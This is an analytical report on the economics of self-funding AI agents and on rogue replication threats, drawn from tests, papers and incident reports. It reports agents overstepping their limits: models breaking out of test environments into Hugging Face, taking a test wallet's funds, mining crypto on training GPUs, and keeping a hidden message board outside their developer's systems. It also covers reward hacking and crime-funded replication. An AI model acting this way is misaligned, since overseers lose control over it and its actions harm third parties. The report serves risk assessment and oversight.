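Businesses run by agents in effect have a small payroll that they must pay as they go, though they are often said to have none. The table compares the costs of several ways to run an agent with the cost of a clerk. The token prices and the hourly cost of MiniMax M2.5 are those given earlier, and the first and fourth rows assume that an agent reads 20 million tokens and writes one million each day. Rental prices vary by chip and contract, so the table uses a round figure of $2.50 an hour for each graphics processor.

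| What the business pays for | Cost per day | How long $1,000 would last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $5.20 | 192 days |
| MiniMax M2.5, running all day | $24 | 42 days |
| One rented graphics processor | $60 | 17 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $100 | 10 days |
| Inference for an average agent in Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent trial | $133 | 8 days |
| A clerk at $20 an hour for eight hours | $160 | 6 days |
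| A server with eight rented graphics processors | $480 | 2 days |

Nearly all of these are cheaper than the clerk, but a founder who works without pay is cheaper still. Costs also vary widely by model. The tests in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* cost $1.80 to run on the cheapest model and $662 on GPT-6 Astra at high effort. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $30 in the same study and reached 91% of a leading score for 11% of the price. An agent paying its own bills would have a strong reason to use a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one only for difficult decisions.

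The table also shows why an agent would rarely want to run its own copy of a large model. An agent that rents a server pays for it even when it has no work to do. But a server can answer many requests at once. If a hundred copies of the agent shared the eight-processor machine, each would pay $4.80 a day, slightly less than for Luna, but all of them would stop if the machine did.

An agent that buys tokens can stop buying them at any moment. Suppose its web address, file storage and a small server cost $10 a month. With $1,000 it could stay dormant for more than eight years. A café that owed $300 a day for a barista and rent would use up the same money in just over three days. The agent could still take orders while dormant, because an ordinary program could watch its inbox and start the model only when an order arrived. If reading a message took 2,000 tokens, it would cost Luna less than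 a twentieth of a cent.

An agent that always stopped betting when it had $100 left could never go broke through bad luck in trading, and the $100 would cover ten months of waiting for conditions to improve. An agent could also pause a seasonal business. One of Fable's businesses sold messages from Santa, and pausing it in January and restarting it the following November would cost about $100. A human shopkeeper running the same business would need another income for most of the year.

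However, waiting only helps if something is going to change. Cheaper inference would rescue an agent whose main problem was its token bill. But Fable's businesses and Andon Café lost money before any charge for inference, so free tokens wouldn't have saved them. Such an agent would need to find a better product or a cheaper way to get customers, and it can't look for either while it is paused.

Dormancy also causes problems. Customers with unfinished orders want their work delivered or their money back. Regular buyers go elsewhere, and a payment company may close an unused account. The developer may also withdraw the model the agent relies on, and the agent then couldn't restart unless it had arranged a replacement. On the other hand, a card processor holding back part of the agent's earnings might release them during dormancy.

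Dormancy therefore suits an agent with few commitments, which usually means few customers. An agent with regular orders to fill has to pay for tokens almost as steadily as a human firm pays wages.

### How long can an agent work before it fails?

Even an affordable agent may make a fatal mistake before its business earns anything. One way to estimate this risk starts from a model's 50% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Researchers measure the length by how long a skilled person would take. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's risk of failing stays constant throughout a task, as in radioactive decay. If so, it completes a task twice as long as its horizon a quarter of the time. Gus Hamilton later reanalyzed the data and found that the risk may fall as the agent progresses. One formula covers both possibilities:

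chance of success = 0.5^((*t* ÷ *h*)^κ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon, and κ (kappa) describes how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. A κ of 1 means the risk stays constant, and a lower κ means most failures come early. Hamilton estimates κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Suppose starting a business takes 160 hours of skilled work, or four working weeks. The table gives the chance of completing that work without a fatal error.

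| 50% horizon | κ = 1 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.002% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 20 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 32% | 41% |

κ has a large effect when the plan is much longer than the horizon, but little effect when the two are similar. This is a problem for long plans, because the estimates of κ come from a few models and have wide margins of error. Some people think κ will stay near 0.7 until models can learn while they work, as people do. That is plausible, but an agent that keeps good notes and follows fixed procedures may get some of the same benefit, as Claudius did in the second phase of Project Vend.

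Forecasting from the table requires another assumption about how fast the horizon grows. If it was five hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months, it will reach 160 hours in January 2029, when a month-long plan would succeed half the time. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 160 hours in October 2027.

An agent could also keep trying. With a horizon of 40 hours and a κ of 0.7, ten independent attempts would give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But if it takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at 22 cents a step, one attempt costs about $2,800, so an agent with $1,000 couldn't finish its first. At one cent a step, it could afford seven attempts, but a model that cheap would probably have a shorter horizon.

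Repeated attempts are also less independent than the 83% implies. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on business tasks that required them to reach a goal, follow a set process and avoid breaking certain protections. GPT-6 Sol passed 61.3% of runs. If the runs had been independent and equally difficult, it would have passed three in a row on 23% of tasks, but it did so on 40%. It tended to pass some tasks repeatedly and fail others repeatedly.

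Both figures would fit a model that can never do about 24% of the tasks and passes the others 81% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts, that model would succeed on only 76% of tasks. The effect could be much larger for starting a business. If one model in five could start a business successfully 80% of the time and the other four never could, the average success rate would be 16%. But an owner who chose a model at random and let it try ten times would have only a 20% chance of success, instead of the 83% expected from ten independent attempts with a 16% chance each.

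Dividing the plan among copies doesn't help by itself, because each new copy has to get through the risky early period again. With a horizon of 40 hours and a κ of 0.7, a fresh copy completes a 16-hour piece 69% of the time, so ten copies complete all ten pieces only 2.6% of the time, while one agent doing the whole plan succeeds 16% of the time. But if something checks each piece and repeats the ones that failed, each piece takes about 1.4 attempts on average, and the whole plan almost always succeeds after about 230 hours of work.

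Good checking therefore helps more than a moderate improvement in κ, but an agent without a sponsor would have to pay someone to check its work or use another copy of itself. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are bad. If an independent checker catches 90% of the bad jobs, 91% of the jobs that pass are good. A copy that shares half of the agent's blind spots would catch only 45% of the bad jobs, and only 65% of the jobs that pass would be good. Running the software or comparing a total with a bank statement is a better check, because the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

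The reliability model doesn't fit the trials very well. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have been about 13 hours by the end of November 2026, giving an agent a 2% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. Yet agents launched all fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' trial, and the best models in the vending simulations keep a business going for a simulated year. Andon Labs had already arranged bank accounts and card processing for the fifteen businesses, however, and starting a simple online shop probably takes much less than 160 hours.

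A business can usually recover from a single error, unlike a long task that one error can ruin. An agent that orders too much bread loses a little money and can order less the next day. Its risk is closer to gambler's ruin, where losses add up until the money runs out, than to radioactive decay. The decay model is more useful when an early mistake, such as choosing a bad product or signing a bad contract, spoils everything after it.

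The formula also leaves out customers, so using it to forecast income means assuming that people will buy whatever the agent finishes. In the trials with real money, the agents finished plenty of websites, reports and offers, but hardly anyone bought them.

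## Self-funding by crime, and tests of self-replication

The agents in the real-money trials struggled most to find customers. An agent that stole money wouldn't need customers, and one running on a stolen server wouldn't have to pay for inference, its largest bill. The startup comparison is therefore much weaker for a rogue agent. Its main dangers would instead be that victims complain, banks freeze or recover the stolen money, and police and security companies look for whoever took it.

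### What crime changes in an agent's accounts

An agent that steals computing power doesn't pay for inference or hosting, so it may need almost no income. Its runway then depends far more on how long the theft goes unnoticed than on how much cash it has.

Fraud is more like an ordinary business, because a fraudster has to reach people and persuade them to pay. Most people ignore messages from strangers. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent unsolicited invoices totaling more than $12,000 and collected nothing from them.

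Criminals also have suppliers. *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018) describes the business of running a network of hijacked computers. The owner pays for malicious software and for infecting machines, and relies on people who handle the money and on hosting companies that tolerate criminals. An owner who sells attacks also has to find customers, for example on hacker forums.

An invented example shows how these costs affect growth. Suppose a rogue agent takes $1,000 a month by fraud and pays $250 to launderers. Tokens and hosting cost $150 a month. Each month there is a 20% chance that a bank or the police shut it down before it collects anything that month. On average, it collects for four months and is shut down in the fifth, so it keeps $3,000 after paying the launderers and spends $750 on running costs. If a new copy costs $1,000 to set up, the remaining $2,250 pays for two.

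Only about 7% of these agents would last a year, compared with nearly 80% of new American employers, but their number would still grow. It would shrink only if the monthly chance of closure exceeded about 34%. A high failure rate among criminal agents that copy themselves is therefore less reassuring than it would be among startups. But the copies would probably all use the same fraud, so a bank that learned to recognize it might stop most of them at once.

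### How much criminals earn

Some evidence on criminal income comes from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) traces about $28.3 million in payments to the Netwalker group between February 2018 and May 2021, and $18.9 million to the Conti group. CryptoTorLocker2015 and Black Kingdom took only about $15,000 each. These totals are revenue rather than profit, and they depend on which bitcoin addresses researchers know about and how they decide that several addresses belong to one group.

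Organized criminals would consider $15,000 a failure, but it would pay for nearly eight years of tokens in the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna example, or five months in the Claude Opus 5.5 one. One cheap agent could support itself with very little crime, though a large population of agents could not.

Large criminal incomes attract more attention. By the same estimates, the DarkSide group took in $9.1 million in less than three months of 2021. DarkSide shut down that May after attacking Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, and the US Justice Department recovered much of the ransom.

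### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made a detailed case that rogue agents could support themselves on a large scale. Its essay *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes a chain of steps:

1. A capable model spreads beyond its developer's control. The developer might publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a thief might steal them, or the model might copy them out itself.
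2. Some copies start running without anyone in charge of them.
3. Those copies get money and use it to obtain computing.
4. They make more copies, until there is a large population.
5. The population survives attempts to shut it down, for example by spreading across many hidden locations.

METR based its income estimate for the third step on business email compromise, a scam in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. It calculated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the existing market for this scam. METR found no decisive barrier at any step.

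The 5% market share is an assumption, not a forecast. Even $100 million a year would be more than ten times Netwalker's average annual revenue in the bitcoin estimates. If agents did earn that much, they could rent about 7,600 graphics processors for a year at $1.50 an hour each.

A series of steps can be unlikely to succeed even if no single step is a decisive barrier. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance, a single attempt would succeed about 3% of the time, but a hundred independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. The strength of METR's argument depends partly on how many rogue agents try and whether they all fail for the same reason.

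METR gave this threat a lower priority than some others, despite finding no decisive barrier to it. That ranking is reasonable because companies and governments own far more processors than rogue agents could plausibly get, and would have AI systems of their own, so rogue agents might survive without ever rivaling them. A larger population of agents would also be easier to notice. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would probably need other abilities that would be dangerous even in a model that couldn't copy itself.

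AI companies have also lowered the priority of self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version drops it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. These changes came while models were getting much better at the skills involved.

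### Tests of separate skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

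Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto a new machine and keeping access to it. All the tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate.

Some published scores are also based on many attempts at each task. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task groups when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. An agent that succeeded on 7% of attempts would reach 50% on that measure. Outside a test, a failed identity check could alert the company running the check, so the agent might not get ten attempts.

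A trial with real money suggests that an AI agent may pass a simplified test of obtaining money yet fail to earn any. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a careers organization that also covers AI risk. This fits the results of the other short trials, though four days is again very little time.

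RepliBench's results can be interpreted in opposite ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It counts RepliBench as weak evidence against autonomous replication, because models fell short of the level needed. It counts an experiment by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for autonomous replication. In that experiment, a small Qwen model copied itself to another machine in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to that machine.

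Uuk and colleagues therefore rated the evidence "speculative", and found that neither study had tested sustained replication against a realistic series of obstacles. They also pointed out that researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test responsibly, because it would mean releasing an agent that might escape. So the lack of realistic evidence is only weak evidence that models can't sustain replication.

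### A test of copying from server to server

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a more complete test in 2026. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table gives results for the first server, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Agent | Model it copied | Successful runs |
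|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The improvement was very fast, since Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were released only nine months apart. But the Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and copied a Qwen model instead. An Opus 4.6 agent that spread this way would produce Qwen agents, which are much worse at making the next copy.

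The researchers also had copies attack further servers. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the servers had different weaknesses. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. At a 33% success rate, three successes in a row would happen less than 4% of the time, so such a chain is probably not typical.

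The researchers helped the agents in several ways. They told each agent to break in and make a copy, and gave it the name of a server that could run the model. Each server had one fairly simple weakness, none of the extra defenses that companies normally use, and login details that the agent could find once inside. An agent on the open internet would have to find suitable servers itself. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main obstacle, because few internet-connected servers have the right processors.

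At a 6% success rate, an agent would need to try about 17 suitable servers to produce one copy. It might have plenty of time, since each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, the agent could make 240 attempts in ten days, enough for about 14 copies if it could find that many suitable servers. If it could reach only five, it would probably produce none.

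The copies also differed more than one might expect from a single model. They used various methods to transfer the weights and set up the software, so a defender couldn't find them all by looking for one fixed pattern. They shared some signs, such as very large file transfers and heavy use of graphics processors, but legitimate AI companies produce these too.

None of these agents had to earn money. Renting the single processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent that steals one saves $24 to $48 a day. But the agent would have to replace each stolen server that the owner recovered, which is a different problem from those that make startups fail.

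### Agents that took resources without permission

The agents in Palisade's tests followed instructions. *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (Harvey, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which GPT-5.3-Codex also followed instructions when it took funds from vulnerable cryptocurrency software. Anthropic (2026) has published cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused Claude models for crime. All of this is evidence of what models can do when someone directs them. There are fewer cases in which an agent took money or computing resources without being told to.

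The most serious incident came to light in July 2026. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a locked test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) adds that the agents ran code in a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They also used other people's accounts on at least four services to move and store data.

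The agents were trying to succeed at a test. OpenAI discusses reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score by unintended means, among the lessons in its technical report on the incident. The agents took outsiders' computing and storage, but nothing in these accounts suggests they were trying to fund themselves.

OpenAI's agents also spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki as a private message board, according to independent researchers whose report Fortune (2026) covered. A message board costs very little, but copies of an agent would need one to coordinate, and this one was outside OpenAI's systems.

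In October, OpenAI described a research model that used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet without permission to finish a coding task. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that the agent needed the funds for transaction fees. The wallet was on a test network, whose currency is not meant to have any value. Slashdot's *An OpenAI Research Agent 'Stole' Test Ethereum to Finish a Coding Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that a model may decide for itself whether an action is harmful and then act without the owner's consent. The agent may have reasoned that taking worthless money would hurt nobody. That reasoning wouldn't justify taking real money, though an agent could find other excuses.

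In a milder case, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its instructions to get computing power, but apparently didn't steal any. It had been told to use GPT-3.5, an older model, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. According to 80,000 Hours, it searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead, after noting that the scoring checked only its answers.

ROME, the agent in the Alibaba-affiliated project, came the closest of these to self-funding because it tried to mine cryptocurrency. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that it used graphics processors set aside for its own training. Mining probably doesn't earn more than the rent on such processors, or their owners would mine with them, so it makes most sense for someone who isn't paying for the hardware. Nobody had asked ROME to mine, and the mining had no obvious connection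 to its assigned work. But ROME was using its developers' machines, so the developers could stop it.

In most of these cases, the agent took something to complete a task and would have had no further use for it afterward. An agent with an open-ended task, such as keeping a business or a website running, could have the same reason to take resources every day. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test for unauthorized copying in which the agent has to keep a service available while an automatic process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. Air and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of this kind by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure and had access to a group of servers.

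Such behavior depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues also cite a study in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to accept harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes between breaking into a system, breaking out of a restricted environment, and escaping completely. In his view, the Hugging Face incident established the first two, and the third is still hypothetical. An agent that breaks out for a few days can rely on computers its developer pays for, but one that escapes completely has to find its own and keep replacing them.

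### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

The easiest place for a rogue agent to get computing power may be the company that made it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR defines a rogue deployment as a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, and might have had a motive to, but couldn't have made it very robust.

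An agent inside a company needs no customers, bank account or stolen server, because it can use the computing its human user can access. 80,000 Hours explains that agents would have much more trouble expanding. They would have to keep their access, make backup copies and keep billing records and activity logs consistent, and one mistake could expose them. METR found that agents made obvious mistakes at this sort of work, such as disguising suspicious commands in ways that made the commands more noticeable.

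METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, adds that agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face incident, which became public afterward, was a much more ambitious break-in than most earlier cases, but its apparent purpose was still to do well on a test.

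METR had unusually good access for this assessment, including to unreleased models and their private reasoning. The companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and could ask METR to leave out confidential details. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. This could make the companies look somewhat better than they are, although the main finding, that agents could start a rogue deployment, is unfavorable to them.

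Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company as separate pathways to harm. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to evidence that its models could survive on their own.

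METR's conclusion about robustness may not hold for long, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. It planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its spring finding applies only where a company controls the machines and investigates actively. If an agent were spread across servers with many owners, no single company would control and investigate them all, and each owner might see only one unexplained program using a processor.

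## Where banks, platforms and computing providers could intervene

The owner of a server may see only a busy processor, but an agent that runs a business also deals with banks, advertising platforms and customers. Each sees a different part of the business, and most could refuse the agent service. However, a refusal has little effect if the agent can switch to another company, and a company that can't tell a rogue agent from an honest customer has little reason to refuse.

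### From the first account to the hundredth

*Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2024) describes an imaginary founder, Sam, who turns a sales dashboard into an online product. To register a web address, Sam needs an email address, a credit card and a phone that can receive a code. He then opens accounts with a cloud provider, an analytics service and a payment company, filling in forms designed for people. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work at a payments startup, regard these steps as barriers to remove, but the companies that run them could also use them to intervene.

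| What the agent needs | Who could refuse | What they see | Similar crisis in a startup | How an agent might avoid the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and tax number | State registry, tax agency | Names on forms | Legal trouble | Trade without a company |
| Bank account | Bank | Identity details, payments | Strangers' distrust of a new firm | Use a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Card processing | Processor, its bank, card network | Sales, refunds, disputes | Cash tied up as sales grow | Accept only cryptocurrency |
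| Advertising | Advertising platform | Advertisements, website, payment card | Spending before demand is clear | Find customers another way |
| Access to a model | Model developer | Text the model reads and writes | Starting cash running out | Run a downloadable model |
| A computer to run on | Hosting company | Network traffic, processor use | Bills that continue when sales stop | None |
| More accounts for copies | All of the above | Many similar customers | Growing too fast | Share existing accounts |

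A sponsor can complete the first three steps in its own name, so a sponsored agent may never face an identity check. An agent that uses a wallet can avoid banks and card processors, but it loses customers who will pay only by card. An agent with a sponsor or a wallet still needs a computer to run on.

### Identity checks at banks

The US regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for a person, date of birth before opening an account. A company can prove its existence with documents such as its articles of incorporation. The bank doesn't have to meet the customer, and it can finish verifying the details within a reasonable time after the account opens. Its procedures must cover when to refuse an account, limit it, close it or report it to the authorities.

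An agent with no legal identity can't truthfully complete this form, but it might pass with a stolen one, because the checks are designed to detect people who lie about who they are, and the rule doesn't require checking whether software filled in the form.

Banks must also monitor accounts for suspicious transactions after opening them, according to the eCFR. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, tells banks that identifying customers is only part of their duties. Monitoring may be more useful against a rogue agent than the initial identity check, since a stolen identity looks genuine but the payments may not fit the person it belongs to.

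US regulators have been loosening some of these requirements. In mid-2025 they let banks obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026). This saves honest customers some effort, but it may also help an impostor who doesn't know the number. Banks also no longer have to identify a company's owners each time it opens an account, according to FinCEN's *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026), so a company that has passed the check once could more easily open accounts for several copies of an agent. The fact sheet accompanies an April 2026 proposal to concentrate enforcement on significant or systematic failures by banks.

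Banks are stricter about agents that enter existing customers' accounts. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep these agents out and that lawyers expect lawsuits. According to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders told a conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Keeping agents out of existing customers' accounts does not stop an agent that opened its own account under a stolen name.

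### Can an AI own a company?

Under US law, an AI can't own a company, because owners must be legal persons, meaning people or organizations that the law recognizes, and an AI is neither. In 2024 Utah also barred its public bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way around this. A person would form a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no owner. Lawyers dispute whether this would work. Many states follow a model law that dissolves a company after 90 days without members, and a bank would still want to know who controls the account.

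The paperwork for forming a company is a weaker barrier than the law. Registration usually requires only an online form and a fee, and in March 2025 FinCEN dropped its requirement for American companies to report their owners. But a company generally has to name a responsible individual to get a tax number, so a rogue agent would need a person's name. It might steal one or pay someone to sign.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people and firms have registration systems that make them answerable in court, while agents have none. One option they discuss is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. This conflicts with existing law, which rarely holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it does.

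The second is to make agents legal persons, as the law did with corporations, so that victims could sue them directly. Suing would help only if an agent had enough assets for a court to seize, and most self-supporting agents would have too little. A victim who lost $50,000 would gain little from suing an agent with $1,000. An agent with a private wallet could also move its money before the court acted.

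Hadfield and Koh also ask how long an agent's bad record should last. A permanent ban might be too harsh for an accidental breach of contract. But if an agent can erase its record, or start again as a new copy with no history, it has little reason to care about its reputation.

### Wallets, stablecoins and European rules

Unlike bitcoin, stablecoins have issuers. The two largest, Circle and Tether, can stop an address from moving their coins, and both have done so. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, requires issuers to have the technical ability to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order. The law takes effect by January 18, 2027. A self-supporting agent that kept its savings in stablecoins because their value is steady would depend on a company that could freeze them. It could switch to bitcoin, but then a fall in bitcoin's price might leave it without enough money to keep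 running.

A stablecoin issuer needs a reason to freeze an address, and it may not know who controls that address. In June 2026, FinCEN and four US banking regulators jointly proposed that issuers identify their customers much as banks do (Federal Register, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026). Issuers would also need procedures for denying service when they can't verify someone immediately, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose customer ID requirements for stablecoin issuers* (2026). The check would apply when someone opens an account with an issuer, but an agent might never open one, because its customers could send coins directly to its wallet.

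In the European Union, banks and cryptocurrency companies already have to identify their customers under national laws based on EU directives. A single regulation will replace much of this law from July 2027 and ban anonymous accounts at cryptocurrency companies. Private wallets will remain legal, but separate rules require cryptocurrency companies to check who controls a private wallet when a customer moves more than €1,000 between it and their account. An agent could therefore hold and spend coins without identifying itself, but would have more trouble turning large amounts into euros.

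### Card processors and advertising platforms

A card processor has more reason than most companies to investigate a new business because it is liable for refunds. It can see when sales rise suddenly or customers dispute charges. If the processor responds by delaying payouts, a rogue agent might face the same cash crisis as a startup, and the processor might also request documents the agent doesn't have.

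Advertising platforms have a lot of power over a business that has no other way to find buyers. Every sale in Andon Labs' November 2026 trial came through Google Ads, so Google alone could have prevented all twelve. Google asks many advertisers to verify who they are and can suspend their accounts. But it mostly sees an advertisement, a website and a payment card, so a funeral program shop run by a rogue agent would look much like one run by a person.

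### Model developers and hosting companies

A model's developer can see more of an agent's business than anyone else, because all the agent's reasoning passes through the developer's computers. In one of Bottleneck Labs' trials, for example, Qwen's reasoning showed why it was sending invoices to strangers, while a bank would have seen only that nobody paid.

Even so, the developer may not be able to tell whether an agent is rogue. Many companies use agents to set prices and write advertisements, so text about running a shop is not suspicious. The developer would need to know whether a person still controls the agent, and the text might not show this. Some developers also promise business customers not to keep or read much of what those customers send.

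An agent can avoid the model's developer by running a downloadable model on rented processors, so the hosting company becomes more important. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, partly to prevent people from training models for cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted. Even if the rule took effect, it would cover only foreign customers, so an agent using an American's name would face only the checks the host chose to make.

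A newer US rule does restrict some rented computing. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on chips. The rule gives data centers a reason to find out where their large customers are based, but a single agent renting one processor under an American name would probably not attract attention.

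### Standards for agents that pay

Payment companies have begun to develop ways for agents to identify themselves. In September 2026, Ant International announced that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on a "know your agent" framework, which would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognize trusted agents. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the companies are collaborating through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Zhuoqun Bian, an executive at an affiliated company, said that a financial firm needs to know an agent's identity, who it belongs to and who authorized it.

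Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, a customer signs a digital record of what an agent may buy, and a seller or bank can check the signature before accepting payment. In November 2026, financial regulators on opposite sides of the world raised the problem of how institutions can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026).

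These standards are mainly designed for agents that buy things on behalf of a person, whereas a self-supporting agent has to sell. They would help a company recognize a well-behaved agent whose owner wants it recognized. A rogue agent could apply for an account as an ordinary small business without mentioning that it is an agent. The standards would expose it only if nearly all legitimate agents had credentials and companies became suspicious of automated customers without them.

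Coinbase's x402 standard has the opposite effect. It lets software pay for a web service with stablecoins as part of an ordinary request, without opening an account. This suits honest agents that make thousands of tiny purchases, but it removes a step where a seller might have asked who was paying.

### Cutting off payments to illegal shops

The best evidence on whether refusing service works comes from websites that sold counterfeit drugs and pirated software, often through spam. Their owners, like a rogue agent, ran businesses and had reasons to hide their identities. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the banks behind these shops for two years.

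In earlier work, the team had found that three banks handled card payments for the websites advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. That is a share of spam emails rather than sales, but it suggests that few banks would take such customers. A shop that lost its web address could replace it within minutes for a few dollars, but one that lost its bank could have hundreds of thousands of dollars withheld and spend weeks looking for another.

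*Priceless* describes researchers' attempts to place 676 orders with 40 sales programs, each of which provided products and card processing to many independent advertisers. Payments for the 429 completed orders went through 30 banks. Companies whose products were being copied also made test purchases, identified the merchant accounts that took the money, and complained to the card networks. An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

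The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from a program that had stopped using an account:

| Result of the next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No more successful purchases | 18% | 21% |

Complaints made programs much more likely to change banks but only slightly more likely to stop selling. The effect on sales looks larger for pirated software, where purchases stopped after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints and 8 of the 44 that did not, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

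Messages from the sellers are stronger evidence that the software campaign worked. One program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because a major software maker complained about every program and pursued each new account. A bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble quickly. Complaints about drug sellers were less thorough, and most of those programs found another bank.

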